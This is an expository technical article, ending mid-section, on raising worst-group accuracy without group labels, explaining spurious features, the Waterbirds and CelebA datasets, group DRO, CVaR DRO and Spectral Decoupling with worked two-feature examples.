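# Improving worst-group accuracy without group labels: CVaR DRO, Spectral Decoupling and Predict then Interpolate compared

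## The problem: high average accuracy, low accuracy on a small group

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to an X-ray image. Machine learning produces one by adjusting a model's parameters until it labels a set of training examples correctly. The model can use any cue that predicts the label in those examples, even one unrelated to what the label describes. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere is called a spurious feature. A stable feature, such as the look of an inflamed lung, keeps its relation to the label in every setting of interest.

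A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as all scans of healthy patients that show a token. The spurious feature suggests the right label for most examples but the wrong one in a small minority group, so a classifier that relies on it will fail on that group while its average accuracy stays high. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. CVaR DRO, Spectral Decoupling and Predict then Interpolate are three methods for raising it when the training examples have no group labels.

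### Waterbirds and CelebA

The experiments mainly use two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made one of them, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds have a forest, while the remaining 5% of each have the other type of background. The background is therefore the spurious feature, and the bird is the stable one.

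CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to decide whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or 0.85%.

The table below gives each group's size in the training set and its test accuracy after ordinary training. The sizes come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), and the accuracies come from measurements in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

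| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
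| CelebA | woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | man, blond | 1,387 | 0.85% | 47.2% |

Average accuracy in these runs was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 95.6% on CelebA. On CelebA, the classifier got 53% of blond men wrong, which is slightly worse than random guessing. There are so few blond men that these errors lowered average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Background predicts the label in Waterbirds much better than gender does in CelebA. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the Waterbirds training set right. In CelebA, labeling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" gets only 55% of the training set right, far below the 85% from labeling everyone "not blond". But women in CelebA are about twelve times as likely as men to be blond, which is enough to make a model misclassify blond men in ambiguous photographs. Liu and colleagues count non-blond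 women as a minority group because they also go against the correlation, although they are the largest group in the dataset. Blond men are the only group that is both rare and goes against the correlation.

The size of the failure depends on how the baseline was trained. Sagawa and colleagues, using default settings and training to convergence, found worst-group accuracies of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. With the same ordinary training method, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% and 79.7% by trying 50 combinations of settings and picking the best using group labels on held-out data. The measurements are also noisy. The CelebA test set contains just 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation of one of their baseline figures there at 3.7 points. Hill and colleagues add that some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. A gap between average and worst-group accuracy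 remains in all these cases, but a method reported to close a 50-point gap may have been compared with a badly tuned baseline.

### Why ordinary training does this

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the classifier does on that example. With two labels, coded +1 and −1, the network produces a raw score $\hat{y}$, the logit. A positive logit means a prediction of +1, and a larger one means more confidence; a standard formula turns it into a probability. The margin is the logit times the label, $y\hat{y}$, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The usual loss depends on nothing but the margin, as in the form that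 Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, use:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}}\right)$$

A confident mistake has a high loss, about 3.05 at a margin of −3 compared with about 0.05 at a margin of 3. But ERM averages the loss over examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size, and the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the total weight.

A network could classify every group correctly by using the bird, so the small group's low weight does not fully explain the failure. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives a common explanation. Networks learn the spurious feature faster than the features that define the class. The spurious feature is enough to classify most of each class correctly, so the networks never learn the class features properly.

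A large network can memorise the remaining exceptions. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group but then failed on new images of waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation small enough to inspect. They gave a linear classifier one spurious feature, one stable feature and 1,200 features of pure noise, and scaled the spurious feature so that the classifier would learn it faster than the others. The classifier, trained with ERM, used the spurious feature for the majority and the noise to memorise the minority examples one by one. The stable feature alone would have separated the classes with an error probability of about one in a hundred billion.

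### Group DRO: the remedy when the groups are known

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. One chooses a set of distributions that the classifier might meet, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. In group DRO that set contains every possible mixture of the known groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can be worse than the single worst group, and the problem reduces to

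$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{i \in S_g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $S_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$, $|S_g|$ is their number, and $L_g$ is therefore the average loss of that group. The 56 waterbirds on land now count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, or for more if their loss is higher.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the example's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Then it updates the network, scaling the example's gradient by its group's weight.

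Knowing the groups was not enough. A network that has memorised the training set has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO little to reduce. Under default settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on CelebA it scored 41.1%, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues then put a far stronger penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8% because the network now misclassified more of the blond men. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, with average accuracy two to four points below ERM's. Liu and colleagues treat such figures as a ceiling for methods that do not know the groups.

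### What "without group labels" can mean

Group DRO requires a group label on every training example. In Waterbirds these labels are already known, because the images were made by pasting birds onto chosen backgrounds. With most real data, someone first has to notice the bias and then pay for annotation. For a toxic comment filter, an example from Liu and colleagues, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

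Methods described as working without group labels usually do without them only on the training set. Liu and colleagues still assume a smaller, held-out validation set with group labels, which they use to choose hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the strength of a penalty or the length of training. For CelebA, that set has 19,867 labelled photographs, although they found that their own method worked just as well with a twentieth of that number. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method they compare, including plain ERM, relies on such a set. Having no group labels at all is a harder problem than the one most benchmarks test.

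Environment labels are another substitute. An environment is a part of the data that comes from one set of circumstances, such as one hospital or one year, and the strength of the spurious feature differs between environments. These labels tend to be easy to obtain because records often show where and when the data originated, and nobody has to know what the spurious feature is to supply them. Predict then Interpolate needs environment labels, whereas CVaR DRO and Spectral Decoupling can run on a single undivided training set. The literature is inconsistent about how to classify Predict then Interpolate. Idrissi and colleagues list both it and CVaR among the methods that use group information, although the CVaR objective contains no group labels.

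### The two-feature example

Photographs are too messy for working out by hand what a method does. Two features with two values each are enough for that.

Take a label that is +1 or −1 equally often, and let the data come from two environments of equal size, each with balanced labels. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 100% of the first environment and 90% of the second, hence in 95% of the pooled data. In the clean version of the example, the stable feature always agrees with the label. In the noisy version it agrees in 80% of cases in both environments, and given the label it is independent of the spurious feature. Multiplying the probabilities gives the noisy version's shares:

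| Spurious feature | Stable feature | First environment | Second environment | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| right | wrong | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| wrong | right | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The data has four groups, one for each combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature. The two majority groups each make up 47.5% of the pooled data, and the two minority groups each make up 2.5%. All minority examples come from the second environment.

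A rule that follows the spurious feature has an average accuracy of 95% in both the clean and noisy versions, with 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups. A rule that follows the stable feature is equally accurate on every group, at 100% in the clean version and 80% in the noisy one.

ERM can fail in both versions, but for different reasons. In the clean version, the stable rule has higher average accuracy than the spurious rule, 100% versus 95%. If a network still relies on the spurious feature, the cause is the course of its training rather than the objective, as in the simulation by Idrissi and colleagues.

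In the noisy version, the objective causes the failure, so more data of the same kind would not fix it. The spurious rule has an average accuracy of 95%, against 80% for the stable rule, and combining the two features does not improve accuracy on the minority. The best logit is the sum of ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, for the spurious feature and ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, for the stable one, each with the sign of the label that feature points to. When the features disagree, the logit takes the sign of the spurious one. The ideal ERM classifier therefore uses the stable feature only to adjust its confidence, and it gets every minority example wrong, with a margin of −1.56 where the stable feature is right and −4.33 where both are wrong.

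Given the group labels, group DRO would learn the stable rule, which has 80% accuracy. No rule built from these two features can do better on its worst group, because only the stable feature can separate the labels among examples that share a value of the spurious feature. Choosing the stable rule lowers accuracy by 15 points on data that resembles the training set. That loss is worth accepting if the spurious feature is likely to mispredict the label more often in use than in training, or if the minority groups matter in their own right.

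Without those group labels, a method needs another sign of the bias. CVaR DRO relies on high losses, Spectral Decoupling assumes that the network has learned one feature too strongly, and Predict then Interpolate relies on the mistakes that a classifier trained on one environment makes on another.

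## CVaR DRO: train on the examples with the highest loss

A classifier that fails on a group has a high loss on that group's examples, and computing the loss doesn't require group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss, where the user chooses α (for example, 0.05).

CVaR DRO bounds the average loss of every group that makes up at least α of the training data, however the group is defined. Group DRO protects only the groups on its list, while the CVaR bound also covers overlapping groups, groups nobody thought of, and groups defined by something the data does not record, sometimes because recording it is not allowed. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of lenders in the United States, who may not ask loan applicants about race except to show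 that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

### The objective in two forms

CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, looked for investment portfolios with little risk of very large losses. The usual measure of this risk, value at risk, is the threshold that the loss exceeds with only a small probability, such as 5%. It is hard to minimise because it can have many local minima. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss beyond that threshold, and they found a formula that makes it much easier to minimise. They also pointed out that the technique would work outside finance.

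For a classifier, the parameters θ replace the portfolio and the training examples replace the market scenarios. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ of $n$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \sup_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

Here $q_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and the supremum is the largest value that any permitted weights can give. ERM gives every example the weight $1/n$, so the cap allows an example at most $1/\alpha$ times that weight. The weighted loss is largest when the examples with the highest losses get the maximum weight, until the weights sum to one. CVaR is a case of DRO in which the set of distributions contains every reweighting of the data within the cap.

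The second form, known as the dual, is the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i(\theta) - \eta\big)_+ \right\}$$

The number η is a loss threshold, and $(x)_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so only the part of each loss above η contributes to the sum. Since the sum divided by $n$ is an average, the expression is often written η + E[(loss − η)₊]/α. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary continuously, but *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the formula holds without that assumption. It therefore applies to a finite training set.

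If ten examples have losses of 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, their average, which ERM minimises, is 0.8. At α = 0.2 the cap on each example's weight is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so the first two examples get half the weight each, and CVaR is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.5. At α = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, so the first two examples together get 0.8 of the weight, the third gets the remaining 0.2, and CVaR is 2.2. At α = 1 CVaR DRO is the same as ERM, and at α = 0.1 or below only the highest loss counts.

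The dual gives the same answer. For α = 0.2, the table tries several thresholds:

| Threshold η | Sum of losses above η, minus η each | η + half that sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The minimum is 2.5, and every threshold between the third-highest loss and the second-highest reaches it. To see why the two forms always agree, take any permitted weights and any threshold:

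$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i (\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

The inequality holds because replacing negative differences with zero and the remaining weights with their cap cannot lower the sum, so the dual is never smaller than the first form. If the threshold separates the highest losses from the rest, the worst-case weights are already at the cap for losses above it and zero for losses below it. The replacements then change nothing, and the two sides are equal.

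The dual is useful in practice because it turns a minimum over a maximum into a single minimisation over θ and η. If the loss is convex in θ, this joint problem is convex too, so every local minimum is global. Papers differ in notation, and the level that Rockafellar and Uryasev write as 0.95 is α = 0.05 here.

### The guarantee

Suppose that group $g$ contains $|S_g|$ of the $n$ training examples, and that its share is at least α, so $|S_g| \ge \alpha n$. Give each member the weight $1/|S_g|$ and everyone else zero. The weighted loss is then the group's average loss, $L_g$. These weights sum to one and $1/|S_g|$ is at most $1/(\alpha n)$, so they respect the cap. CVaR is the largest weighted loss that the cap permits, and therefore

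$$L_g(\theta) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \quad \text{for every group with } |S_g| \ge \alpha n$$

Computing the right-hand side requires no group labels. Among the ten examples above, any group of two or more examples has an average loss of at most 2.5.

A bound on a group's average loss also bounds its error rate. With the logistic loss, a misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). A group's error rate is therefore at most its average loss divided by 0.69. A CVaR of 0.1 nats would guarantee at least 85% accuracy on every sufficiently large group.

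The guarantee weakens gradually for groups whose share $p$ of the data is smaller than α. If losses are never negative, such a group's average loss is at most α/$p$ times the CVaR, so the bound is twice the CVaR when $p$ is half of α.

The proof applies to the examples used to compute the losses. As with group DRO, the bound doesn't help on new photographs if the network has memorised its training set. Even without memorisation, robustness can require more data. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) proves that robustness sometimes makes a model improve more slowly as the sample grows.

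### From investors to unknown users

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used this kind of guarantee to protect groups of users that a company cannot identify. They were concerned about a feedback loop. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some stop using it, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next version works even worse for them.

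Their method is closely related to CVaR DRO. It limits the chi-square divergence, an average of the squared changes in weight, instead of capping each weight. In the dual, this squares the excess of each loss over η, so the highest losses count for more. They proved that the resulting worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss of every group that makes up more than a given share of the data.

They then simulated repeated retraining with two groups of users. The minority group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs under ERM but stayed at about 80% under DRO. They also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and had crowd workers retype tweets with them. DRO raised median satisfaction on the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85, though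 it did slightly worse than ERM on the majority dialect. These results support training on high losses in general, but they are not direct evidence for CVaR, since Hashimoto and colleagues chose chi-square partly because it did better in their tests than other divergences.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong treat the data as a mixture of two unknown populations, one of which makes up at least a fraction α, and want the model to do well on that population whatever it is. If a population can be any joint distribution over inputs and labels, the loss on the worst such population is exactly CVaR. They consider this too cautious because the worst fraction can consist largely of examples whose loss is high by chance. Their version first averages the loss over the labels that a given input could have, then finds the worst fraction of inputs. The two versions are the same when the input fully determines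 the label.

### One training step and its cost

Neural networks train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, because processing the whole training set for every update would take too long. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed the obvious way to do this with CVaR. With a batch of $m$ examples, one update goes as follows:

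1. Draw $m$ training examples at random and compute their losses under the current parameters.
2. Sort the losses from highest to lowest.
3. Give the highest ones the weight $1/(\alpha m)$ each until the weights sum to one. The last example to get any weight may get only a remainder, and all the others get zero.
4. Multiply each example's gradient by its weight, add them up, and move the parameters a small step against the sum.

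If the ten losses above came from one batch and α were 0.2, the update would average the gradients of only the first two examples.

The procedure has a bias, because the worst examples in a small batch are usually milder than the worst examples in the whole dataset. With a batch of one, the only example gets all the weight, and the method is just ERM. With batches of five drawn from the ten examples at α = 0.2, each batch counts only its highest loss. That averages 1.99, well short of the true CVaR of 2.5. Levy and colleagues prove that the error always goes in this direction and bound its size:

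$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CVaR of a batch}\big] \;\le\; \frac{C\,B}{\sqrt{\alpha m}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ is a constant. The variance of the update, meaning how much it fluctuates from batch to batch, is at most proportional to 1/(α$m$). Both bounds depend on α$m$, which is the number of examples that get weight. Halving α therefore takes a batch twice as large to keep the same bounds.

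The total computation also rises as α falls. Levy and colleagues' most efficient algorithm needs on the order of $1/(\alpha \varepsilon^2)$ gradient computations to come within ε of the best possible CVaR, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on the size of the training set or the model. ERM needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so protecting groups as small as 1% of the data can take around a hundred times as much computation. Earlier guarantees for stochastic training on the dual grew with $1/\alpha^2$, which would make the factor ten thousand. Levy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that learns from randomly drawn examples can improve on $1/\alpha$ in the worst case.

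In experiments with linear classifiers trained on features from pretrained networks, the bias was much smaller than the bound, and it was small for nearly every batch size above ten. The full-batch method needed 9 to 36 times as much computation as batches of 50 to 5,000. The paper's most efficient algorithm in theory removes the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but its updates fluctuated so much that plain minibatches did better.

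Their experiments also tested whether DRO helps the worst-off group, with both CVaR and chi-square objectives. In one, the training data was 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. DRO cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM and barely affected the average loss, but accuracy on that subgroup improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points and average accuracy fell by about 1.

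The guarantees on total computation assume a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. The bounds on bias and variance hold without this assumption, and the update works with any network.

### The clean two-feature example

Suppose a classifier is being trained on the clean version, where the stable feature always predicts the label correctly, but has so far learned only the spurious feature, which it follows with 95% confidence. Its loss is −ln 0.95, about 0.05 nats, on each majority example and −ln 0.05, about 3.00 nats, on each minority example. The average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20. The minority examples are the 5% with the highest loss, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is 3.00, about fifteen times the average.

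What happens next depends on the slopes of the two objectives. Write the logit as $a s + b c$, where $s$ and $c$ are the labels (+1 or −1) that the spurious and stable features point to, and $a$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights on them. The margin is $b + a$ on the majority and $b - a$ on the minority. The classifier starts at $a$ = 2.94 and $b$ = 0, where the slopes are:

| Objective | Slope in $a$ (spurious) | Slope in $b$ (stable) |
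|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | −0.095 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.95 |

Training moves each weight in the opposite direction to its slope. At first, ERM does not change the spurious weight and raises the stable weight slowly. CVaR raises the stable weight ten times as fast and lowers the spurious weight at that same rate.

The two objectives also have different optimal spurious weights. If the spurious weight $a$ is nonzero, at least 5% of the examples have a margin of $b - |a|$, and CVaR at α = 0.05 is the loss at that margin. CVaR's optimal spurious weight is therefore zero for any $b$. With $b$ = 3 and $a$ = 0, the loss is 0.05 on every example in all four groups. At the same $b$, ERM's optimal spurious weight is 1.57, which gives the majority a margin of 4.57 and the minority a margin of 1.43.

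CVaR thus finds the stable rule without group labels if α is small enough. The guarantee covers each minority group only when α is at most 0.025, because each makes up 2.5% of the data. But in this symmetrical example, the best classifier ignores the spurious feature for any α up to 0.1. At α = 0.1, minority examples get half the total weight at the starting point. At α = 0.5, they get only a tenth, and the best classifier uses the spurious feature again.

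Batch size also matters. With α = 0.05 and batches of 20, each update trains on a single example. About 36% of batches contain no minority example, so those updates train on a majority example.

### CVaR training in 2026

Some recent work applies CVaR to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model for several levels of α and finds it only slightly worse than models trained for a single level. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses CVaR in preference training, where a model learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, and tests the method on safety data with severity grades for harmful answers.

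Other researchers apply CVaR to whole environments instead of single examples. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of environments. But an environment can have a high loss merely because its data is noisy. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) addresses this problem for models that predict a number. In each environment, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Londschien applies CVaR only to the square of the average error, so noise alone does not increase an environment's weight.

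*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) proposes a method meant to protect small groups and guard against outliers. It replaces the uniform cap with 1/α times a reference weight that can vary by example. *Lower- and upper-$C^2$ integrands* (2026) gives new theory for nonconvex losses, with CVaR as one case.

### What the method assumes

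Instead of group labels, CVaR DRO requires the user to know α, the fraction of the training data in the smallest group worth protecting. If α is too large, majority examples get most of the weight, and if it is too small, each update depends on a handful of examples. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so the guarantee covers them only if α is at most 0.0085. At α = 0.0085, the network trains on little more than one photograph from each batch of 128. Choosing α by checking worst-group accuracy on held-out data would require group labels for that data.

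The method also needs a classifier that can achieve low loss on all the examples. The guarantee holds for any classifier, but a bound of 3 nats is too high to protect any group. In the clean example, the stable feature lowers the loss of all four groups, so the bound can become very small. If some examples keep a high loss under every good classifier, perhaps because their labels are wrong, they can fill the worst fraction. CVaR then stays high however well the classifier does on the minority groups.

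## Spectral Decoupling: penalise large logits so that weaker features are learned

Spectral Decoupling adds a penalty on large logits to the loss and, unlike CVaR DRO, weights all training examples equally. It has no α to choose, trains without groups or environments, and takes one extra line of code. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* to remedy a training failure in which a network stops learning useful features because another feature already gives most examples a low loss.

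### How one feature slows the learning of another

With the logistic loss, an example with margin $u$ enters the gradient with a weight of $1/(1+e^u)$, which is also the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.05 at 2.94 and 0.007 at 5. Once a strong feature has given an example a large margin, the example contributes almost nothing to the learning of its other features. The resulting slowdown or halt in learning those features is called gradient starvation.

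In the clean two-feature example, the loss has a slope of −0.5 in the stable weight when both weights are zero. Once the classifier follows the spurious feature with 95% confidence, the slope shrinks to −0.095, less than a fifth of its initial size. Half of the remaining slope comes from the minority, since each minority example contributes 19 times as much as a majority example but is 19 times as rare. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports a similar ratio in trained networks, where examples that contradicted a strong shortcut produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as examples that agreed with it. Starvation therefore mostly affects the majority examples, which also display the stable feature.

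Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with the two-moons dataset, in which the points of two classes form interlocking crescents. A boundary that follows the crescents must curve, which requires both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. A small network with 500 hidden units learned such a curve when no straight line could separate the classes. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the crescents, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Its training loss was nearly zero, so hardly any gradient remained for further learning. The logit penalty restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), other common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not.

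Dominant features can crowd out better ones in real images too. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images of tissue, textiles and terrain, among others. Networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse patterns, such as shading, although finer detail predicted the label better. Removing the coarse patterns from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% on test images with added fog. They did not try Spectral Decoupling, but their result shows that a dominant feature can lower accuracy even when the test data resembles the training data.

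### The theory: features, strengths and coupling

Pezeshki and colleagues simplify their theory by treating the network as a linear function of its parameters, considering only two classes, and analysing starvation between two features.

The linear treatment is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, whose parameters barely move during training. Let θ be the change in the parameters since the start, with outputs also measured from their starting values. The logits on the $n$ training examples are then

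$$\hat{y} = \Phi_0\, \theta$$

where each row of $\Phi_0$ contains the derivatives of one example's logit with respect to all the parameters. Multiplying each row by its example's label turns logits into margins. Let $Y$ be the diagonal matrix of labels. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix into independent directions:

$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^\top$$

In this theory, feature $j$ is one of those directions, column $j$ of $V$. Its strength $s_j$ is the $j$th diagonal entry of $S$, and column $j$ of $U$ gives the amount of the feature in each example. If all the entries in that column of $U$ are positive, the feature points to the right label in every example. The network's response to the features is $z = U^\top Y \hat{y} = S V^\top \theta$, so $z_j$ measures how much the network has learned to use feature $j$.

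Next comes ordinary training with weight decay, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The logistic loss makes the equations for this hard to solve directly. The derivation therefore gives each example a dual variable, written $\beta_i$ here because α already stands for the CVaR level, and uses the identity

$$\log(1+e^{-u}) = \max_{0<\beta<1} \big[ H(\beta) - \beta u \big], \qquad H(\beta) = -\beta\log\beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$$

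The maximum lies at $\beta = 1/(1+e^u)$, so the dual variable is the example's weight in the gradient. For fixed β the best parameters are $\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda} V S U^\top \beta$. Substituting them leaves a problem in β alone, and gradient ascent on it with learning rate η follows

$$\dot{\beta} = \eta \left( \log\frac{1-\beta}{\beta} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, U S^2 U^\top \beta \right)$$

The logarithm is the margin that corresponds to each $\beta_i$, and the second term is the margin that the parameters produce. Training ends when the two agree. The off-diagonal entries of $U S^2 U^\top$ couple the examples, so the weight of one example can change the margin of another. The coupling vanishes if all features have the same strength or if each feature occurs in only one example, but neither is likely in real data.

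The definition of starvation compares end points of training. Let $z_j^*$ be the response to feature $j$ when training has converged. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

which means that making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network using feature $j$ less. Theorem 2 gives a case where this must happen. It takes two features, with a matrix $U$ that differs from the identity by a small rotation, and assumes that the first feature is stronger. The response to the second feature then falls as the first becomes stronger still. The proof starts from the uncoupled solution, which has a closed form, and adds the weak coupling as a small correction.

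Pezeshki and colleagues also ran an experiment with two training examples and a larger rotation, with entries of 0.8 and 0.6. They raised the strength of the first feature from 2 to 6 while holding that of the second at 2. Solving the equation above for this case with λ = 1 gives a response to the first feature that rises from 1.46 to 3.62 and a response to the second that falls from 0.21 to 0.16.

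### Replacing weight decay with a logit penalty

Spectral Decoupling removes the weight decay term and penalises the squared logits instead:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \hat{y}_i^2 \right]$$

In the linearised network the sum of squared logits equals $\lVert S V^\top \theta \rVert^2$. Weight decay charges the same price for movement in every direction, whereas the new penalty charges each direction in proportion to its squared strength. The best parameters for fixed β become $\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda} V S^{-1} U^\top \beta$, and the margins they produce are

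$$U S V^\top \theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, U S S^{-1} U^\top \beta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \beta$$

The strengths cancel, and so does $U$, because $U U^\top$ is the identity. Each dual variable now follows an equation of its own:

$$\dot{\beta}_i = \eta \left( \log\frac{1-\beta_i}{\beta_i} - \frac{\beta_i}{\lambda} \right)$$

This cancellation gives Spectral Decoupling its name, and it holds for any number of features and any initial coupling. In the experiment with two examples, the responses at λ = 1 are 0.56 and 0.08 regardless of the first feature's strength. Both are smaller than under weight decay because the penalty keeps all logits small, but strengthening one feature no longer reduces the response to the other.

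Informally, the penalty encourages a network to learn new features rather than become more confident in those it already uses. Either can lower the loss on a training example, but more confidence in an old feature also enlarges the logits of all the other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty. Learning a new feature can help the example without making the network overconfident on the others.

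None of the three simplifications holds for an ordinary image classifier. Its features change during training, it may have many classes, and it has many features. Pezeshki and colleagues sketch an extension to more classes and argue that the two-feature result applies to features in pairs. For ordinary networks, their evidence for the method is experimental.

### The clean two-feature example

The figures below come from minimising the objectives for the clean version of the example, with the loss averaged over examples. They do not appear in any of the papers.

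As before, $a$ is the classifier's weight on the spurious feature and $b$ its weight on the stable one, so the margin is $b + a$ on the majority and $b - a$ on the minority. With the logit penalty, the loss on an example with margin $u$ is $\log(1+e^{-u}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}u^2$, because the squared logit equals the squared margin. This curve has a single lowest point $m$, where its slope is zero:

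$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \lambda m$$

The solution is about 1.63 at λ = 0.1 and 3.36 at λ = 0.01. The average loss is lowest if every example has the margin $m$. The classifier can achieve this only with $b = m$ and $a = 0$, so the spurious feature gets no weight. The same holds if the spurious feature has three times the scale, because the penalty depends on the logits and not on the size of the weights.

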